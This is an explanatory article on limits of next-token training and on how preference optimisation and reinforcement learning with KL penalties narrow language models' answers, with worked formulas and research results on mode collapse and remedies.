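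In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how models' error rates change over a long task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far higher than the model's error rate on the first turn.

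The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did on turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible. Accuracy also fell somewhat with an error-free record, because the text had grown long. Sinha and colleagues suggest that next-token training causes the models to make more errors after seeing earlier ones. A record full of mistakes is evidence that whoever is writing makes mistakes, so a good predictor would expect more of them. The errors are therefore not independent, which in this case makes long tasks harder than the formula implies.

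But the effect disappeared in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn. R1, the reasoning version of V3, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. R1 still generates its text one token at a time, so this improvement did not require the redesign LeCun called for. Sinha and colleagues also used the compounding formula to show that raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the length of task it can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693.

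### A first step that training does not teach

The compounding argument assumes that each single prediction is nearly right. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that next-token training can fail to make predictions even that accurate, and they designed a simple task to show it.

The task uses a graph, a set of numbered points joined by arrows. Several separate paths lead out from one starting point, like the arms of a star, and the goal is the far end of one of them. The prompt lists all the arrows in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and the model has to write out the path between them. For example, a small star with its start at 5 and its goal at 31 might have these arrows:

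$$12\to48,\quad 5\to77,\quad 20\to66,\quad 48\to31,\quad 5\to12,\quad 77\to20$$

The answer is 5, 12, 48, 31. The easy way to find it is to work backwards. The only arrow into 31 comes from 48, the only arrow into 48 comes from 12, and the only arrow into 12 comes from the start.

During training, however, the model predicts each point from the correct earlier points, a practice called teacher forcing. To predict 48, it is given "5, 12", so it only needs to find the arrow that leaves 12. It can predict 31 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut fails only for 12, because two arrows leave 5.

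A model learns the shortcut quickly. Its loss on the later points then falls close to zero, so they no longer train it to trace the path back from the goal. Only the first choice still provides a training signal for this, and the signal is weak. A model that guesses between the two arms has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token. To do better, it has to chain several look-ups together, and if one of them is wrong, the result is no better than a guess. Getting three-quarters of the procedure right therefore doesn't lower the loss, so training can't reinforce partial progress.

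Suppose a path requires four look-ups and the network could use any of ten operations for each. If each correct look-up lowered the loss separately, training would have to try at most 40 possibilities, compared with $10^4$, or 10,000, if only the complete chain lowered it. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that, under certain assumptions, the search grows exponentially with the length of the chain, though they acknowledge that they have not formally proved their arguments.

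They tested transformers and Mamba, a network with a different design, using 200,000 training graphs in each experiment. The test graphs were new but had exactly the same shape as the training graphs. GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model that had already learned from ordinary text, gave these accuracies on paths of five points, counting the start:

| Method | 2 paths | 5 paths | 10 paths | 20 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
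| Guessing which path to take | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Ordinary next-token training | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| Predicting the whole path at once | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 0% |
| Next-token training, path written backwards | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Models trained the ordinary way did no better than guessing. When the researchers placed them on a random arm, the models nearly always followed it to its end, whether or not the goal was there. The exception was stars with twenty arms, where the models had trouble learning even the training examples. When the researchers supplied the correct first point, a small transformer completed nearly every path, even with 40 points. The failures therefore came from an uninformed choice at the start rather than from errors accumulating along the path.

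The third row of the table shows teacherless training, the remedy Bachmann and Nagarajan propose. It replaces the visible part of the answer with filler tokens, so the model has to predict every point from the graph alone and cannot use the shortcut. GPT-2 large became accurate on the later points first, which suggests that it learned to work backwards from the goal. But models are hard to train this way. GPT-2 large failed completely on two paths of 20 points, the small transformer succeeded only on the easiest graph, and Mamba failed on all of them.

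Models succeeded far more often when they wrote the path backwards, even though this changes only the order of the tokens. A perfect next-token predictor would solve the task in either order, so the failure comes from how the network learns, not from the optimum of the objective. More examples of the same kind may not fix it, because the shortcut fits them too.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with fiction. In their example, Bob betrays his friend Alex and later turns out to be a double agent who failed on purpose. The story's author had to know this when writing the betrayal. A model in training sees the betrayal before it has to predict the explanation, so it may learn to explain earlier events without learning to prepare for later ones. It would then produce arbitrary twists and contrived resolutions. They acknowledge that this conjecture is not straightforward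 to test.

### Toy tasks with many right answers

A star graph has one correct path, but a request for a pun or a puzzle has many good answers, and the user may want one that nobody has written before. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built four small tasks of this kind in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*.

Two of them require new combinations of known facts. In sibling discovery, the training data come from a hidden family network, and each example lists two children followed by the parent they share. The model must produce new examples in this form. The researchers compare this to the pun "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The word that links shoes and spies comes last, but the writer has to think of it first. In triangle discovery, the model must name three points, all linked to one another, in a network it has learned.

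The other two tasks require new patterns. In one, the model has to write a scrambled list of links that would join up into a circle. In the last, the links have to form a single line. Two lists count as the same if the same reordering unscrambles both, even if their points have different names. A model therefore gains nothing by just renaming the points in an existing list.

To measure originality, the researchers drew many samples from a model and computed

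$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{number of distinct samples that are valid and not in the training data}}{\text{number of samples}}$$

Suppose that 70 of 100 samples are valid, that 40 of these copy training examples, and that 12 of the other 30 are repeats. That leaves 18 samples, so the score is 0.18. The researchers know everything in the data they used for the task, so people can't disagree about which samples are new, as they could when rating creativity.

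The researchers explain the poor scores by extending the star graph argument. After seeing two siblings, a model can identify the parent they share, so it never has to learn to choose a parent first. Instead, it has to learn directly which child can follow which. With 100 parents of 50 children each, a model that chose the parent first would need to learn only 5,000 links between parents and children, while one that learns pairs of siblings has to cover nearly 250,000. Next-token training can still succeed in principle, but it needs much more data, and they expect this disadvantage to shrink as the training set grows.

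They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion weights, with the next-token objective alone and another with a mixture of that objective and teacherless training. The mixture raised the score on all four tasks, by a factor of nearly five on sibling and triangle discovery. Both models generated their samples one token at a time, so the gain came from training and not from a different way of generating text. The model with only next-token training lost most of its points by repeating training examples, not by producing invalid samples.

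Small models benefited less from teacherless training, and some did not benefit at all. A diffusion model of similar size, which starts with every token masked and fills in the sequence over several rounds, scored up to five times as high as they did with next-token training.

The researchers also changed the source of randomness, which is usually the random draw of each token. With their method, seed-conditioning, each training example begins with an arbitrary string of characters, and the user supplies a new random string for each new sample. The output varied even at temperature 0, where a model normally returns the same answer to the same prompt. Gemma produced almost no original answers when sampled at a higher temperature without seeds.

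A seed may help by letting the model settle on one idea at the start. Without it, the model has to compute next-token probabilities that account for every idea it might still pursue. Nagarajan and colleagues say they do not yet understand why meaningless seeds help. The method works only if the developers included seeds in training, so typing random characters before a question to an existing assistant does not test it.

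### What carries over to large models

Nagarajan and colleagues write that failure on a minimal task guarantees failure on more complex ones, which would follow if a model had to learn the complex task from the same sort of data with no other help. But large models have much other training that may help. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that a model could solve the star graph if its earlier training had included path-finding with the steps written out. They did not test models as large as Llama 2, and they consider it unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text.

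Written reasoning removes the main difficulty of the star graph. Next-token training works well when the path is written backwards, so a model that first writes the path from the goal to the start, and then reverses it, never has to guess. Some human text includes such working, and later training can reward a model for producing it. Such working is harder to get for stories, because the author's plan rarely appears on the page. Nagarajan and colleagues add that writing out ideas one by one may be a poor way to search for original ones when there are very many candidates.

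Predicting several tokens has brought smaller gains in tests on practical tasks. Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarise news articles. Among the larger models, teacherless training produced slightly more varied summaries than next-token training at equal quality on one collection of articles, but the difference was not always noticeable on another.

Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025), in *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers*, consider pure teacherless training unsuitable for general text, partly because the model must produce its whole answer in parallel. Their method keeps the ordinary next-token loss but also inserts extra tokens into the training text and trains the model to predict, at each one, a token several places ahead. The finished model runs without the extra tokens. In experiments with Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, the method improved on ordinary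 fine-tuning in mathematics and summarisation, even when both used the same amount of computation. An older method, which adds separate output layers for later tokens, seemed to lose its advantage with larger models or more data.

The toy tasks show one way next-token training can go wrong, but not that it limits large models. None of these experiments tested a large model on long fiction, where a hidden plan matters most and people are least likely to write out their steps. In mathematics, where people often write out their steps, the existing evidence suggests that training models to look further ahead is useful but not essential.

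### Improbable answers to exact questions

Large models have shown a different weakness on tasks that need no originality. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that a model trained to predict the next token would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task does not depend on likelihood. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

One task used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along in the alphabet. The decoding rule is the same for every message. For likely answers, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For unlikely ones, they replaced some of the words with improbable words of the same length and shuffled the result into strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51%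 of the likely sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. When asked to reverse the order of a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% of the time if it was not.

Bayes' rule accounts for the pattern:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{answer})\,P(\text{answer})$$

If a model knows the cipher perfectly, the first factor on the right is zero for every answer except the correct one, so it makes no difference how common the answer is. If its knowledge is imperfect, the factor is also above zero for some near misses. Suppose the model assigns the coded message a probability 100 times higher under the correct decoding than under a familiar sentence with similar letters, but the familiar sentence is 1,000 times more common. The wrong answer is then ten times more probable than the correct one. In one such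 error, GPT-4 decoded a message about something that was not exactly planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

The models also did better on more common tasks. Both decoded the most common shift cipher, which moves each letter by 13 places, much better than one that moves each letter by two, although the second is no more complicated. GPT-4 correctly translated 42% of sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin but only 23% into a rare variant.

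McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable answers are harder for models trained on next-token prediction, not impossible. They used plain prompts that did not ask for step-by-step work, and they knew that better prompts would raise the scores. They also did not analyze the effects of post-training, so the results fit their explanation but do not prove that next-token training alone is responsible.

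In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained through reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. The model decoded 92% of the messages with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4. The model also used more reasoning tokens for improbable answers on all four tasks where the researchers compared token use.

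The effect of task rarity shrank more clearly. o1-preview was almost equally accurate on common and rare versions of the original tasks. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9%. A difference reappeared on harder versions of the tasks. When all the words in a list began with "i", the model was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

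These scores are two years old and are a poor guide to current models' accuracy. The explanation may still apply when a model is unsure of the correct answer, because it can then give a more familiar one instead. McCoy and colleagues suggest handing such work to a component that doesn't use probabilities, such as a Python interpreter. A few lines of Python can decode a shift cipher correctly whether or not the message makes sense.

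## What preference optimisation rewards

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model should know about a popular misconception without asserting it as often as people do. Preference optimisation therefore trains the model to give the answers people choose when they compare two. The optimal model under this objective no longer copies the frequencies of any text. Under common settings, it gives nearly all the probability to one answer, even if the raters were almost evenly divided.

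### From comparisons to rewards

In the usual procedure, a fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt and a rater picks the better one. Developers then assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which each answer $y$ has a hidden score $R(y)$, called its reward, and a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{R(y_1)}}{e^{R(y_1)}+e^{R(y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(y_1)-R(y_2))}}$$

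Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If the rewards are equal, raters split evenly. A gap of 0.2 means 55% prefer the answer with the higher reward, and a gap of 1.39 means 80% do. To estimate the rewards, developers typically take a copy of the language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train this reward model to maximise the probability of the raters' actual choices. With enough comparisons, the estimated gap approaches $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer the first answer.

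The reward therefore measures how widely raters agree that an answer is better, not how much better they think it is. If 55% of raters love C and the other 45% find it useless, C's reward lead is only 0.2. If everyone finds A very slightly better than B, the reward gap has no upper limit.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

RLHF trains the language model, whose distribution over answers is $\pi$, to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The quantity to maximise is

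$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, and $\beta$ determines how strongly the objective penalises it. Developers want this penalty partly because the reward model was trained on the reference model's answers and may score very different ones inaccurately.

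To find the optimum, define a distribution

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the model, and the KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

In the running example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. With these rewards, raters are evenly split between A and B, and 55% prefer C when comparing it with either one.

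| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Optimum, β = 0.01 | 0.00000001 | 0.000000006 | 0.99999998 |

With a strong penalty, the raters' mild preference for C has little effect. With a weak one, C gets nearly all the probability, even though 45% of raters preferred the alternative. C overtakes A when the reward gap of 0.2 equals $\beta\ln 6$, at a β of about 0.11. If raters had slightly preferred A instead, so that A had a reward of 1.2 and the others 1.0, a β of 0.1 would give A a probability of 0.92 and B 0.06, and C would fall from 0.10 to 0.02.

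DPO reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$R(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$$

When two answers to the same prompt are compared, $\beta\ln Z$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train on the comparisons directly. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

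$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

With enough comparisons and a flexible enough model, this loss has its minimum at $\pi^*$. In practice, DPO and RLHF may fall short of $\pi^*$ in different ways, but developers who switch methods because their model has become monotonous are still training toward the same distribution.

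### When collapse is the correct solution

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues examine the shape of this optimum by comparing two answers at a time:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With a β of 0.001, which the researchers describe as common, a reward that is 0.1 higher makes one answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that was equally likely before training. Collapse onto a single answer is then the correct solution to the problem the developers set, so a perfect learner would return the same answer every time.

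Answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model, because the last term is zero. Correct answers in mathematics usually have equal rewards, because a checking program gives each one a reward of 1. A stays six times as likely as C at every value of β, so developers who weaken the penalty to let the model explore further don't increase C's share relative to A's.

Researchers have often blamed the direction of the KL penalty, since the "reverse" form used here has a reputation for seeking out a single peak. The "forward" form, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, has a reputation for covering everything the reference model covers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum has a different formula:

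$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)}$$

The constant Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. In the running example, a β of 0.1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.28, 0.14 and 0.59, which favours C more than the reverse penalty does. At a β of 0.01, the forward penalty is much gentler than the reverse penalty and leaves A with about 3%, but C still gets more than 95%. The forward penalty also preserves the reference ratio between equally rewarded answers, so changing the direction of the penalty does not restore balance.

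The researchers tested their argument on a task with two correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, to output either 1 or 2 at random, and gave the same reward for either number in the right format. With ordinary training, all but one of the runs ended with a model that produced only one number, usually 1, which the base model was already more likely to produce.

The formula explains only part of this result. Equal rewards should preserve the base model's ratio, so every run should have ended with the same mixture of 1s and 2s. A run that settled on the less likely number cannot have reached the optimum. The objective did not favour an even mixture, but the training process must also have contributed to the collapse.

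### Above zero but out of reach

Other researchers credit the same penalty with preventing mode collapse. Rafailov and colleagues write that it maintains diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* gives a proof that every answer keeps some probability, and presents it as a proof that mode collapse cannot happen. This proof is mathematically compatible with the argument of GX-Chen and colleagues, which rests on the same formula.

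The proof counts a model as collapsed only if some answer's probability reaches zero. GX-Chen and colleagues set a stricter standard that requires every high-reward answer to have a high probability. At a β of 0.01, A has a probability of about one in 80 million, which meets the first standard but not the second. A user would need roughly 56 million samples for an even chance of seeing A at least once. The paper that contains the proof also notes that the optimum concentrates on the best answers as the penalty approaches zero.

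The penalty preserves more variety than having none, because without it C's small lead would give C all the probability. But the proof also requires finite rewards, and that condition fails when raters are unanimous. If they all prefer A to C, the DPO loss keeps falling as C's probability approaches zero, however large β is, so C's probability keeps declining until training ends.

### How a majority becomes a monopoly

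Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, apply the formula to groups of raters who disagree. Suppose that a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$ to $y'$, and these are the only two answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the optimum becomes

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

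The exponent $1/\beta$ is 10 when β is 0.1 and 100 when β is 0.01, and they report that developers usually choose values in this range. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the majority's answer ends up with these shares:

| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | practically 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | practically 100% |
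| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

At a β of 1, the model gives each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it. At a β of 0.1, an answer preferred by 60% of raters appears 98% of the time, because the 60:40 ratio is raised to the power 1/β, and $1.5^{10}$ is about 58. Someone who asks the model would not know that 40% of the raters disagreed.

This also affects problem solving. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates solve the problem, and they always do, a model that uses them 40% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in sixteen attempts. But a model trained with a β of 0.1 uses coordinates only 1.7% of the time, so its chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen attempts is 24%.

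They also claim that preference optimisation makes models use one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even when people have no strong preference between them. The formula supports this less well. If people are truly indifferent, the ratio between the synonyms stays the same as in the reference model, and a 51% preference for one gives it only a 60% share at a β of 0.1. One synonym would almost disappear only with a β near 0.01 or some other source of bias.

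Developers sometimes want to amplify the majority preference. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer 70% of the time and repeats a popular mistake 30% of the time, and 70% of raters prefer the correct answer. At a β of 0.1, the optimum gives the correct answer more than 99.99% of the time, compared with about 84% at a β of 1. In HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, raters disagreed in 37% of cases, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be random error. When disagreement is random error, a low β works like a majority vote. But raters enter the formula only through $p$, so a careless rater has the same effect as one with different tastes or politics. The formula also amplifies the majority's errors just as strongly, so if most raters like answers that agree with them, the model will learn to agree.

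### A preference for the familiar

The calculations so far treat the rewards as accurate measures of what raters think of an answer's quality. The rewards are less accurate if raters favour familiar text. Zhang and colleagues call this tendency typicality bias and present it as an alternative to explanations based on the training algorithm.

One can model the bias by adding a bonus for familiarity to an answer's real quality $Q(y)$, with the logarithm of the reference probability as a measure of how familiar the answer is:

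$$R(y)=Q(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The number α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum produces a factor $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, which equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$. The result is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{Q(y)/\beta}$$

If A, B and C are equally good and α is 0.1, the bias is so weak that only about 54% of raters choose A over C, although the reference model produces A six times as often. With a β of 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Sampling from the reference model at temperature 0.5 would give the same probabilities, but training changes the weights, so the effect is present even at temperature 1. With a β of 0.01, the exponent is 11 and the probability of A is 0.9995.

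An objective that rewarded only quality could not make A more dominant among equally good answers. Typicality bias fills this gap in the argument about equal rewards, because it always gives slightly more reward to whichever of those answers is already most likely.

The data and the objective also strengthen each other's effect, because the exponent depends on α divided by β. With the same raters and a β of 1, the optimum would be 0.62, 0.29 and 0.09, hardly different from the reference model. Developers can therefore reduce the damage by finding raters who value unfamiliar answers or by strengthening the penalty. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the raters' bias.

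The formula for typicality bias is a simplification. Each added token lowers the probability of the whole answer, so taken literally the formula implies that raters prefer short answers. It makes most sense for answers of similar length. Typicality bias also cannot explain the results with the numbers 1 and 2, because a program rather than a rater assigned the rewards.

### Without a KL penalty

Some developers leave out the KL penalty, as the Allen Institute did in the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think. Training then maximises only the expected reward. If the rewards for A, B and C are 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, the only optimum gives C a probability of 1. If all three rewards are equal, every mixture of A, B and C has the same expected reward, so whether the model keeps its variety or loses it entirely depends on how training moves the probabilities.

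Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this movement. (A different Sinha led the earlier experiment with running totals.) They consider an idealised model that has one softmax score for each complete answer, and they assume that training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, with no sampling noise. The ratio between two answers $i$ and $j$ then changes at the rate

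$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, its reward minus the model's current average reward. The advantage is multiplied by the answer's probability because training reinforces an answer each time the model generates it, which happens more often for common answers.

Suppose that half of the model's answers are wrong and get a reward of 0. The other half are A, B and C in the ratio 6:3:1, and each gets a reward of 1. All three have the same advantage, 0.5, but A's score rises twice as fast as B's and six times as fast as C's. According to the equation, by the time only 1% of the answers are wrong, the correct ones are about 88% A, 10% B and 2% C. C's share of the correct answers has fallen from 10% to about 2%, even though A and C always get the same reward.

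Sinha and colleagues' equation does not support their conclusion that collapse is inevitable even with equal rewards, whatever the algorithm. As wrong answers disappear, the advantage of the correct ones approaches zero and the drift slows. The drift also depends on the update rule. A method called natural gradient removes the probability that multiplies each advantage, so in the same idealised model equally rewarded answers would keep their ratio. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective itself, giving it a single optimum in which equally rewarded answers keep their ratio from the reference model. The equation does show that a common learning rule can narrow a model's answers even when the objective allows any mixture of them. A similar drift may have contributed to the collapse in the experiment with 1s and 2s.

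In one of their experiments, a program learned to move through a grid to either of two goals with the same reward. There were 35 routes to the first goal and 7 to the second. The researchers trained it with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models, and added a bonus for random behaviour. The program found both goals early in training, but by the end it went to the first nearly every time. Something similar could happen in text if one idea has many more acceptable wordings than another.

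They propose dividing each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. If ten correct samples consist of six As, three Bs and one C, each A gets about 1.7, each B 3.3 and the single C 10, so each kind of answer gets 10 in total. Under this rule, the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards. Equal rewards lead to probabilities of a third each, and rewards of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 lead to 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38. According to their proof, the training lowers a cross-entropy, the same kind of loss as in next-token prediction, but the rewards, instead of human writing, determine the frequencies the model should match.

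They tried this on Gemma-3 4B, using puzzles with several valid solutions, and measured the share of valid solutions that the trained model produced in repeated sampling:

| Task | Ordinary GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Find cause-and-effect diagrams that fit experimental results | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Find stacks of blocks that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Find logical formulas that fit given outputs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

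The ordinary training in this comparison included a KL penalty, which was not enough to preserve the variety. But these puzzles were small, with at most four variables in a diagram, and a program could recognise when two solutions were the same. In open-ended writing, nearly every sample is worded differently, so developers would first have to decide which essays count as the same answer. Sinha and colleagues also acknowledge that their probability estimates become noisy when there are many possible outcomes.

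### Objectives with diverse optima

GX-Chen and colleagues keep both the expected reward and the KL penalty but adjust the reward. In their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), developers choose a threshold above which an answer counts as good. The good answer with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor $z$, and every good answer receives the reward

$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\bigl(\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\bigr)$$

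The bonus exactly offsets the answer's low starting probability. With a threshold of 1.0, all three answers in the running example count as good, and A is the anchor. At a β of 0.1, the rewards become 1.00 for A, 1.07 for B and 1.18 for C, and the optimum gives each answer a probability of one third. C loses the benefit of its higher original reward because MARA treats all good answers alike. If the threshold were 1.1, only C would count as good, and the optimum would be as uneven as before.

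In the task with 1s and 2s, many of the MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often while still learning the required format. The gains were less clear in a more realistic test, which trained Qwen3-1.7B on a sample of real chat prompts. The model's average score from a second reward model, not used in training, was 1.17 before training, 1.32 after GRPO and 1.45 after MARA with the usual penalty. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 4.14 after the same version of MARA. Each of these counts had a standard error of about 0.25, so the difference between GRPO and MARA could easily be chance. MARA with the forward penalty did better, at 4.62. However, on a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning, neither version of MARA improved on GRPO, and all the trained models scored below the untrained one.

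These results suggest that MARA can improve quality without further loss of variety, but they provide little evidence that it restores variety in open-ended writing. Part of the difficulty may be that MARA gives equal probability to each good string of text, whatever its subject. If there were ten good poems about a river and one about a thief, the model would produce a river poem ten times out of eleven.

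Slocum and colleagues change the penalty instead. The KL penalty does two things at once. It rewards entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are, and it discourages answers that are improbable under the reference model. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each a separate weight. If λ is the weight on entropy and β the weight on staying close to the reference model, the optimum is

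$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\lambda}\,e^{R(y)/\lambda}$$

Setting λ equal to β gives the ordinary optimum. With λ set to 1, the optimum no longer amplifies majorities, so a 60% preference leads to a 60% share when the reference model gives both answers equal probability. With a β of 0.1 and a λ of 1, the probabilities in the running example become 0.34, 0.32 and 0.35.

The same setting also weakens the reference model's protection against nonsense. An answer with a reference probability of $10^{-10}$ keeps a factor of 0.1 in the formula, compared with 0.95 for A. Because nonsensical strings vastly outnumber sensible ones, the reward model has to give low scores to nearly all the nonsensical ones. Slocum and colleagues found that intermediate values of λ worked best and that quality fell at higher values.

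A larger λ resembles a higher sampling temperature, but it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. This keeps the answers in the same order of probability, which token-by-token temperature may not do. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF and asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. In both of their examples from ordinary DPO, the doctor was called Amelia. At a token temperature of 1.4, a story could break down into fragments of code. With Soft Preference Learning, the names varied and the sentences stayed mostly readable.

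Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than raising DPO's temperature on all nine combinations of a quality measure and a diversity measure, and it beat every alternative sampling method on six. In mathematics, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. With 128 attempts at each of the hardest GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning outperformed ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. This fits the geometry example, since variety is useful mainly when the most popular approach to a problem fails and there is a way to recognise a correct answer. The models were small by current standards, and a language model made some of the judgements of quality and diversity.

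All these methods still train a model to earn rewards, and all of them have optima that spread probability over several good answers, so neither reward maximisation itself nor the use of a fixed objective explains monotonous answers. The narrow optimum comes from a weak penalty combined with rewards that differ slightly for reasons developers may not care about, and from a reference model that was already uneven. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, depending on the model and the data, fine-tuned models can also give more varied answers than those they are meant to match.

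Developers who use a different formula still have to make some judgements themselves. MARA needs a threshold for what counts as good, inverse probability scaling needs a rule for when two answers are the same, and Soft Preference Learning needs a decision about how much a minority view should count. The right choice depends on the question. If 40% of raters prefer a different name for the doctor in a story, a model can reasonably use that name in 40% of its stories, but it should never give the wrong dose of a medicine, even if 40% of raters prefer that answer.

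## How much variety post-training removes

The formulas alone do not show how much variety real models lose, because training rarely reaches the optimum of preference optimisation, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before it. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety the Olmo 3 models lost at each stage. On average, the finished assistants kept little more than a third of the base model's variety in meaning, and most of the drop happened during SFT.

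### How researchers measure variety

"Time is a river that never stops" and "Like a stream, the hours keep flowing" share almost no words but make the same comparison. They may count as one answer or two, depending on how variety is measured. Karouzos and colleagues applied four measures of variety to 16 answers to the same prompt.

The lexical measure is the number of distinct words and short phrases in the answers, divided by the number expected in that amount of text. The two metaphors would score as very different on this measure.

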